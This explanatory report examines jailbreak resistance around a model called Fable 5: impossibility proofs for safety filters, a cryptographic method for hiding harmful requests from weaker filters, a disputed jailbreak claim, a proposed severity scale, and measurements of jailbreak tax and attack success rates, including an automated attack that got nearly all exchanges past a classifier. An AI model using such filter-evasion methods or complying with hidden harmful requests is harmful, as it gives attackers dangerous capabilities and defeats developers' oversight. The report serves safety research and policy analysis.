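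The closest available evidence comes from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), which tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Anthropic reports that Fable's cyber safeguards made the answers less useful and that Zhipu eventually gave up. This is good evidence that a subject filter can hinder distillation when the attacker wants the ability the filter blocks, though it is a single case that Anthropic saw only from its own side.

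Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, because its staff judged those models' safeguards weaker. It used the other developer's model as the main source of answers and Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. Fable's filter thus protected Fable, but Anthropic did not report how much worse the alternatives were for training, so it is unclear how much the filter slowed Zhipu down.

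## What the impossibility proofs show

In June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, White House officials reportedly told Anthropic that they would approve the model's release only if nobody could jailbreak it. Wired first reported the demand. According to Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, security experts said that no developer could meet this condition. Myle, in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, gave a similar account and suggested access controls and logging as realistic alternatives.

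Anthropic had already objected when it withdrew the model, saying in a statement quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic still described full robustness as "probably impossible" for any AI model and compared jailbreaks to the flaws in all software. The government therefore seems to have accepted less than it had reportedly demanded.

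"Impossible" could mean that nobody knows how to build such a model, or that nobody ever could. The long record of broken safeguards supports the first claim, but the second needs a proof. Researchers have published several such proofs since 2023, and how far they apply to Fable 5 depends on their assumptions.

### Judging what a text means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from a definition. Let P be the set of texts that the developer permits. A censorship mechanism is a function *f* that takes a text *x* and returns

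*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* is in P, and otherwise some other text that is in P, such as a refusal.

The rules that define P can concern form, such as a list of banned words, or meaning, such as a ban on malicious software. A computer can easily check rules about form, but rules about meaning are harder because the filter has to determine what a program would do.

For programs in general, this problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Glukhov and colleagues derive this from Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers every non-trivial question about a program's behaviour. The idea comes from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, in which he proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever.

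Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program would do something harmful. Someone could give it a program that first runs a harmless calculation and then does the harmful thing. That program does harm only if the calculation finishes, so the filter's verdict would reveal whether the calculation finishes. This would work for any calculation, so the filter would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

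*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states more precisely when this limit applies. It calls a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

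Real models have a maximum answer length, so they can produce only a finite number of texts. In principle, a complete list of the forbidden texts would be an exact filter. Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm could produce such a filter for every possible length, but their result does not rule out an exact filter for one particular model.

Infinitely many errors can also be very rare in practice. For any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The proof shows that such a filter exists but gives no general way to build it.

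Undecidability rules out only a method that works for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out. Engineers already do this for some critical software. If a program must finish within a known number of steps, a filter could also judge it by running it.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar limit for AI systems that check whether programs enter harmful states. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no set of guardrails can be robust against adversarial prompts. Neither kind of argument shows how often a real filter fails.

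### Disguised and divided answers

Glukhov and colleagues add a second result for texts of limited length, since real answers are finite. They assume that a disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can turn it back into the original. They also assume that the model can apply any reversible disguise a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which disguises the user can undo. Any answer might then be a forbidden text in disguise, so a filter that checks only answers must permit everything or nothing.

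This conclusion depends on treating an answer as a violation whenever it could carry a hidden meaning. Under some private code, a soup recipe could stand for anything, but no developer would block recipes for that reason. The user also has to tell the model how to disguise its answer, and a filter that reads the request can see those instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover filters that consider requests and answers together, as Fable's do.

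Glukhov and colleagues' third argument is that a user can combine permitted answers into a forbidden one, as the testers of Fable 5.1 later found in practice. They add that this helps an attacker only if the answers contain something the attacker did not know or could not easily have made. For example, a user could get any text by asking for its letters one at a time, but would have to know the text already to ask for the right letters.

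The paper recommends that developers treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access control and user monitoring. Trusted access programmes and 30-day retention fit this advice. A developer could also restrict the model to a fixed list of approved requests and answers, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table.

### A filter with less time than the model

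The second major result concerns whether a filter can protect a model while doing much less computation than the model does. Ball, Gluch and colleagues examined this question in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) and published a revised version as a conference paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

In the proofs, the filter reads each prompt and either blocks it or passes it on. Its designers can send the model test prompts while they build the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal calculations. It must accept nearly all prompts from some source of innocent requests, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. These requests must be varied enough that the filter cannot memorise them.

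The main theorem can be put as follows:

*For every such source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the model obeys the harmful prompts, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.*

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but nobody else can open without a long series of calculations. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed up the work. Cryptographers have good candidates for these puzzles, but their security depends on unproven assumptions.

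The proof relies on hiding a harmful request so that the model has time to recover it but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it must either pass both or block both. A filter with enough time could find the harmful request, because the text contains it. This differs from the problem with the repair requests in Amazon's report, whose text did not contain the user's purpose.

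The size of the gap in computing power matters. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Greg Gluch gave at MIT, state it precisely. If the model takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than

*t*^ε

steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. As an illustration, suppose that ε is 0.5 and that the model takes a trillion steps. The theorem then covers only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter that took 1% as long as the model would take 10 billion steps, well outside that range.

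Anthropic's classifiers of early 2026 added about 1% to the computation. If their running time was a similarly small fraction of the model's, this version of the theorem might not cover them even if they had no access to the model's internals. They could still be insecure, because a stronger theorem could cover them or an ordinary attack could defeat them.

Ball and colleagues (2026) conclude that the resources spent on safety "must match or exceed" those spent on capability. This goes beyond their theorem, which leaves open a wide range of filter strengths between very weak and as powerful as the model. Even equal computing power might not be enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that prompts designed for an equally powerful filter could perhaps fool it, and that its developer would face the same alignment problem as with the model.

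### Checking the answer as well

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read the model's answer, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For every model, there exist another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones. This theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

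The researchers choose the measure of harm along with the model, so their proof applies to harm that is hard to recognise in the text. Their example is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that an output filter would be trivial to build if harmful answers were easy to identify.

In cybersecurity, a specialist can often recognise a complete exploit with a named target, so an output filter may catch it even if the request was well hidden. General programming material that someone later uses in an attack is much harder to judge. Fable's classifiers read the whole exchange, so an attacker who hides the request must still get the answer past them.

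Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. A weak filter may not understand a request well enough to detect the danger, while a model that can answer the request may be able to. They therefore argue that the capable model must help judge what it does, instead of leaving this to an external filter.

### How Fable 5 differs from the model in the proof

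The researchers designed the model in the main theorem to recover hidden requests and obey them, by wrapping an ordinary model in a program that looks for such requests. The theorem shows that no weak filter can be relied on to protect every possible model. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that it therefore does not show that an honestly trained, deployed model is open to jailbreaks.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but warn against dismissing it for that reason. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that control payments on a blockchain). People had considered the flaw a theoretical edge case.

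There is also some evidence that ordinary models will answer hidden requests. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues hid forbidden requests in a form that several commercial chatbots could decode but the filters could not. The chatbots answered the requests without needing any special preparation.

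However, Fairoze told the magazine that the team had not really used any cryptography, so the theorem's guarantee that no fast filter could detect the requests does not apply. A developer could probably train a filter to recognise that form of concealment. The experiment is good evidence of a weakness in those products, but it does not show that the weakness is permanent.

Ball and colleagues also tested two small public filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, without adding any concealment. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. Filters that miss this many known attacks fail for more ordinary reasons than a lack of time to solve a puzzle, so these results provide little evidence about whether the theorem's limit matters in practice.

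Fable 5 also has defences that the theorem doesn't cover. Even if the model recovered a hidden request, its training might lead it to refuse, so an attacker would have to get past both the filter and that training.

Hidden work was less of a concern with 2023 models, which often made arithmetic mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues expected tool access to remove this limitation, and current models routinely write and run code. But when a tool recovers a hidden request, the result may return to the conversation as ordinary text, which Fable's classifiers also check.

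The probe fits the theorem's assumptions least well. A filter that can't see the model's internals has to recover the hidden request itself, while a probe can use what the model has already computed. If Fable recovers a request in order to answer it, its activations should contain some trace of that request that the probe could detect.

This is a reason to expect probes to help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. A probe may not recognise an unusual request even when the model's internals contain the relevant information, and in Fable's cyber filter the larger classifier never checks what the probe misses. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse methods that use a model's internals, but doubted that anyone could easily guarantee that such methods are reliable.

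Ball and colleagues were mainly concerned with filters run by someone who cannot inspect the model, such as an outside auditor. They recommend that government auditors get access to the weights. Anthropic already has access to its own models' weights, so it is in a better position than the filter operator in the theorem.

### Controlling actions instead of text

Amer and colleagues identify a case in which exact enforcement is possible. Even if no filter can predict what a program will do, a monitor can watch it run and stop it just before it takes a forbidden action. This works perfectly if the operator can list the forbidden actions, observe every action and stop any forbidden one in time. A company that runs Fable as an agent on its own computers could use such a monitor to prevent the model from deleting files or opening certain network connections.

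The method offers less protection against misuse, because an attacker can copy an exploit out of the answer and run it on their own computer, where Anthropic cannot observe or stop it. Anthropic can only intervene before the model delivers the text, and Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor at that point faces the same limit as a filter. If no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy, no monitor can decide it perfectly either.

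### What follows for the demand

These proofs substantially support the claim that perfect filtering is impossible, but only within limits. They rule out a general method that would work for every program, and a weak external filter that would work for every model. They do not prove that an exact filter for Fable 5 cannot exist. They also give little or no support to the claims that bypasses are easy or that filters are useless.

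The argument about hidden purpose gives a simpler objection to the White House's demand, because a filter that blocked every request that helps an attacker would also block honest users who send the same words. If the demand covered only answers that are forbidden no matter who receives them, perfect enforcement might be possible for one model, but Anthropic would still have to show that it had succeeded. Testing can reveal a jailbreak but cannot show that none remains. A proof would need an exact definition of a forbidden answer, and Anthropic's policy is written in ordinary language and leaves many borderline cases.

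The proofs give little support to the claim that bypasses are easy to find. In the main theorem of Ball and colleagues, the harmful prompts take little computation to produce only because the researchers also designed the model that obeys them. Someone attacking Fable would have to find a method that works on the model Anthropic built. Quanta's headline is right that some protections "will always have holes", but those holes can be very hard to find. Anthropic says that successful jailbreaks of Fable take a lot of money and effort. Only tests with skilled attackers can show whether that is true.

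The claim that filters are useless is wrong, as a simple model from Amer and colleagues helps to show. Let α be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ the smallest loss such an answer causes. The average loss per request is at least

α × σ × λ

In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, α is 0.00001. If the filter misses 1% of the harmful requests, one attacker succeeds each day on average. If a better filter cuts σ to 0.1%, one succeeds every 10 days. The impossibility proofs don't rule out this kind of improvement, which could prevent a great deal of harm.

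The same example shows why an average error rate can mislead. Even one missed attack in 10 million requests could be unacceptable if it disabled a hospital network. Attackers also adapt, so σ may rise after the developer has measured it.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether better filtering could eliminate harmful answers. They gave filters around several models more and more computation. The measured rate of harmful answers fell at first, which is evidence that filtering helped, and then levelled off above zero. But the researchers identified harmful answers by keywords, so some of the remaining cases may have been harmless, and several of the filters were crude. The levelling off is therefore only weak evidence that filtering can never eliminate harmful answers.

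Amer and colleagues suggest a more workable requirement that would set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, and name who reviews the errors. For example, a government could cap the share of tasks in which a skilled team with 100 hours and a fixed budget obtains a working exploit. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier is closer to this than a promise to block everything, but it does not cover a team that can change its approach.

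## Minor, narrow and universal: how serious a bypass is

If "jailbreak" means any way of getting past a safeguard, Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 within days of its launch by asking for repairs. The word would also cover a technique that made the model write working exploits for anyone, which would call for a very different response. Knowing only that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore little help in judging the danger.

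Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three classes by what they unblock:

| Class | What gets past the filter | Possible example on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful | A search for a flaw that other tools also find |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | A working exploit for one program |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Exploits for most programs the user names |

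Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity because each one lets an attacker do little. On 30 June 2026, it classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

The three classes mix two properties, so some cases fit poorly. Minor and narrow jailbreaks differ in how harmful the result is, while narrow and universal ones differ in how many tasks the technique works on. A technique that unlocked the whole safety margin but nothing beyond it would work on many tasks but be nearly harmless. A technique that worked only once could still reveal an unknown flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use.

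"Universal" also needs a threshold. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders up to $35,000 for jailbreaks of its biology filters, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers they get to a set of harmful questions are. It defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the question. For hacking, Anthropic's June statement used a looser definition, a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". A technique that worked on six forbidden tasks out of ten might meet the second definition but not the first. A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak is easier to interpret if the developer also says how many tasks a technique had to work on to count as universal.

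### The disputed claim of June 2026

Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker reported getting useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The published evidence was several screenshots and a text the hacker presented as Fable's system prompt.

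Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. In its view, the hacker had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which is a known weakness of nearly all language models and does not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

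Part of this dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Three weeks later, it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counts safety training as a safeguard. Under the later definition, anyone who talks Fable out of a refusal has jailbroken it, even if the answer is harmless. Pliny may have got past the model's training without getting past a classifier. None of Fable's four classifiers covers psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject could show only that the training had failed.

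Screenshots cannot settle the rest, partly because the fallback means that Opus 4.8 may have written an answer in a Fable conversation. Anthropic could match the original requests to its stored traffic and show an independent examiner which model wrote each answer and whether a classifier had fired. Specialists could then compare the answers with what a search engine or a weaker model provides. The hacker would also have to repeat the result on new tasks chosen by someone else, in a subject that the classifiers cover.

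Without that evidence, the claim of a serious jailbreak is unproven. Anthropic's rebuttal is more specific than the claim, but outsiders cannot check it because only Anthropic has the records it relies on. Anthropic's review of usage could also find only the kinds of misuse that its monitoring can detect.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft scale that Anthropic published in July replaces the three classes with a score. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic calls its version Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, and gives points on four axes:

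| Axis | What it measures | Few or no points | Many points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
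| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces many outputs gets a lower score for capability gain if the attacker needs hacking expertise to tell which of them work.

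Reviewers add up the points, and the total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Its example of CJS-4 is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. At that level, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

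If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known trick that anyone could use would get points for ease, breadth and discoverability even if it gave an attacker nothing useful. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a demonstration of SQL injection (an attack that slips commands into a website's database) is rated CJS-0 when it comes from common tutorials.

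The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it if the output is especially dangerous, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another known problem. These adjustments are necessary because adding up points undervalues some serious findings. For example, a difficult, secret technique that reveals one grave flaw gets most of its points from capability gain alone.

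The ban on lowering a level keeps a developer from calculating a high score and then arguing for a lower level. It gives less protection against a developer that awards too few points in the first place, especially since a single zero on the first axis ends the process.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw that also appeared in the tests of Fable 5.1, to illustrate the role of capability gain. In its examples, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model and gets it to identify the flaw.

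Two of the examples are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell then, so capability gain is high. A technique that works only on this flaw gets no points for breadth, and the rest of its score depends on how easy it is to obtain and use. Reviewers could then raise the level because the flaw was new, critical and present in a lot of software.

The third example is set today, when every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. Capability gain is now zero, so the finding is CJS-0 however easy or widely known the technique is. The model's answer is essentially the same as at the earlier date.

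A level can also rise while the model stays the same. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence gets no points for discoverability, but full points once somebody posts it online. The developer should therefore date each score and recalculate it when the technique or the available tools change.

### Measuring uplift against a moving baseline

Capability gain is the scale's name for uplift, which Brown and colleagues calculated as the difference between two success rates. For a bypass, uplift is A − B, where A is the attacker's success rate with the bypassed model and B, the baseline, is the best rate the attacker could reach without it. The baseline rises whenever a better tool becomes available, so uplift falls even if A stays the same. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly notes, in discussing thresholds for dangerous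 abilities, that an advanced ability may later become commonplace in defence.

The Firefox tests show how quickly this can happen. In June, Mythos 5 scored 88.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.8%, so a perfect bypass of Fable 5 would have added 79.6 percentage points for an attacker who already had Opus 4.8's abilities. By September, Opus 5 had reached 52.4%. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, the same bypass would then have added only 36 points for an attacker with Opus 5's abilities.

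But Opus 5 has its own safeguards, so the baseline is open to dispute. An attacker who cannot get past them does not have the ability that the 52.4% measures. An ability counts fully towards the baseline only if attackers can use it, and the clearest case is an open-weight model, which they can run without any filters. Open-weight models also raise the baseline permanently, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas the baseline may fall again if a developer withdraws a hosted model or improves its safeguards.

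Anthropic's comparison was fairly convincing for Amazon's report because other models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It would have been weaker if those models had also needed one. If several companies released equally dangerous models with weak filters, each could point to the others and rate the capability gain from its own jailbreaks as zero, even though attackers would be much better off than before any of the models existed. Capability gain is the right measure for deciding whether fixing one jailbreak would help, but a poor measure of how much danger the industry as a whole has created.

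### Who sets the score

At present, the developer usually makes this comparison, which is easy to bias because so many of its parts are open to dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers have reason to understate severity because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and says that these companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

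Anthropic's programmes differ in how open they are. In the biology bounty, Anthropic grades submissions by an internal rubric at its sole discretion, and participants may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. The newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Outsiders can at least dispute a score when both the scale and the findings are published.

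Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and have an independent organisation receive reports, grade them and notify all affected developers. Until then, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and a company's leadership to sign off whenever the company overrides that expert. Published counts of these overrides would show whether a company routinely downgrades its own failures. These checks seem a better remedy than a more detailed scale, because the most disputed judgement is what an attacker could have done without the bypass, and that will always require some discretion.

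Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises similar doubts about a scale that the developers themselves maintain, and cites the history of CVSS as a warning. For years, US agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the basic score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with one that considers more of the circumstances. The newsletter predicts the same problem for jailbreak scores, because a bypassed customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a bypassed agent that controls a company's servers.

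That objection is strong when an attacker hijacks someone else's AI system. It matters less for the misuse Fable's filters are meant to prevent, because an attacker with their own account can connect the model to any tools they like.

The emphasis on experts is a more serious weakness. To get the highest score for capability gain, a jailbreak must produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. A result that saves an expert ten minutes might let a novice do something they couldn't do before. There are also more novices, so a modest gain for each of them could add up to more harm than a large gain for a few specialists. Whether information is "already public" also matters less for novices, since they may not know what to search for or which instructions to trust.

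There is some evidence that unskilled attackers benefit. Virtual Uncle's *The Gap Between Elite Hackers and Amateurs Just Collapsed* summarises an Anthropic study of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The blog concludes that AI has closed the gap between them, but a count of techniques does not show how well anyone used them, and the study covers only people Anthropic caught. It would be better to score novices and experts separately, comparing what each group can do with the model against what it could do with the best other model available to it.

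The security non-profit OWASP is also developing a scale, called AIVSS, for AI vulnerabilities in general. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, lists people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the US agencies NIST and the NSA among the other founders. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 and a set of standard tests, at least one of which gives points for specific dangerous content in the answer. An answer gets the same result on such a test every year, which makes comparison easier but does not show whether the answer still helps an attacker.

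Neither post introducing Anthropic's scale named a company or government that had agreed to use it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the draft and were still calling on other developers to join the work and extend it to dangers beyond hacking.

### Does a bypassed model keep its abilities?

A jailbreak can get an answer from the model but make that answer worse. The model may misread a heavily disguised question, or lose track of the problem while following the attacker's other instructions. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If it is large, an attacker who bypasses Fable 5's filters gets less than the full abilities of Mythos 5, and so less uplift.

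*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in accuracy after a jailbreak, using harmless questions with known answers. The researchers trained models to refuse subjects such as mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked how many of the answers were right. Dangerous questions would have required an expert to judge each answer and an unrestricted version of the model for comparison.

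Researchers tried eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss was near zero for some attacks and over 90% for others. Attacks in which another language model rewrites the question did worst, perhaps because rewriting often changes the question slightly.

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested newer models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time with its reasoning effort at the maximum. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional testers. For each one, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They measured the loss as

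loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

The questions came from five harmless biology and science benchmarks. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for the weakest and strongest configurations, with the jailbreak scores averaged over all 28:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
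| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (planning work with DNA) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

When jailbroken, Haiku lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average and Opus lost 7.7%. Opus, the stronger model, was better at working out what a disguised question meant, so it had more of its ability left for answering. Even when jailbroken, Opus scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

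Because the questions are multiple choice, these percentages understate both the damage to the weaker model and the difference between the models. A model that guesses gets about 25% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. Haiku lost 64% of its accuracy above that level, while Opus lost about 8%.

The most worrying result comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its accuracy under the attack. On 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got between 92% and 100% of exchanges past Anthropic's classifier, depending on which of three models the researchers used. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got past it. The test predates Fable 5 and did not involve the cyber filter, but it shows that an attack can evade a strong classifier without making the model noticeably worse.

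Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. This is notable because they work at Anthropic, and the opposite conclusion would have made the company's safeguards look better.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the attack and can be close to zero. Nikolić and colleagues tested older models and included mathematics, where one early mistake can make the later steps wrong. The later study used stronger models, attacks by more experienced people and the best of ten ways of asking. It also found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall.

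Long tasks may be different. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 work as an agent on 30 biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. The average could be too high, because the researchers adapted attacks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker might adapt them better. It could also be too low, because the agent often stopped disguising its work partway through, and a real monitor would probably have halted it.

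This matters for Fable's cyber filter, since building an exploit is much closer to a long agent task than to a multiple-choice question. If *d* is the share of ability lost to the jailbreak, the earlier formula becomes

uplift = (1 − *d*) × A − B

where A is now the model's success rate without any loss. Applied to the Firefox figures, it gives the following uplift in percentage points:

| Ability lost to the jailbreak | Compared with Opus 4.8 | Compared with Opus 5 |
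|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 36.0 |
| 7.7% | 72.8 | 29.2 |
| 40% | 44.2 | 0.6 |

The same bypass could thus be a serious failure or nearly worthless, depending on two numbers that reports of successful jailbreaks usually omit. The losses in the table come from biology tasks and an older model, so they cannot replace a measurement on Fable. Anthropic could make that measurement by running known jailbreaks on Mythos 5, which has no cyber filter to block them, and counting how many of the Firefox exploits the model still completes.

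## Automated tests: what an attack success rate shows

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which a set of attacks gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who want thousands of attempts usually have software make them, often with one language model attacking another. The rate depends both on the attacked model and on the testers, who decide which forbidden requests to use, which attacks to try, how often to try them and what counts as a success.

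### What the percentage counts

Suppose testers attack 100 requests 50 times each and succeed once on each of 30 requests. They could report that 0.6% of attempts succeeded or that 30% of requests did. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that researchers mix such measures, sometimes within a single comparison. For example, the developers of a new attack on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, reported that it succeeded 89% of the time and an established attack 31%. But they collected 392 answers per request with the new attack and judged the most promising one, while they collected only one answer per request with the established attack. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

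Repeating requests can be enough to produce a high attack success rate against a weak model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. Their judge rated at least one answer a success for 83% of the requests. The study that compiled the requests reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, though it used a different judge.

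Many of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of 10 requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything dangerous.

With Fable 5, testers also have to decide whether a harmful answer from the fallback model counts as a successful attack. It should count in a test of the whole service but not in a test of the filter alone, because the filter worked. The same attack could therefore have different success rates in the Claude apps and through the API, where the fallback is optional.

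### Many tries at a small chance

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% over 1,000 tries and almost 100% over 10,000. A filter that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 is therefore a weak barrier to someone who can automate the attack and keep an account open.

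The formula also helps interpret a test in which every attack fails. In early June 2026, Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5 had drawn 2,000 submissions without a success. For 2,000 independent failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 0.15%, because at that value a run of 2,000 failures would happen only 5% of the time. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tries.) But if *p* were 0.15%, an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed 78% of the time. So even if every attack fails in a test of this size, persistent attackers might still usually defeat the filter.

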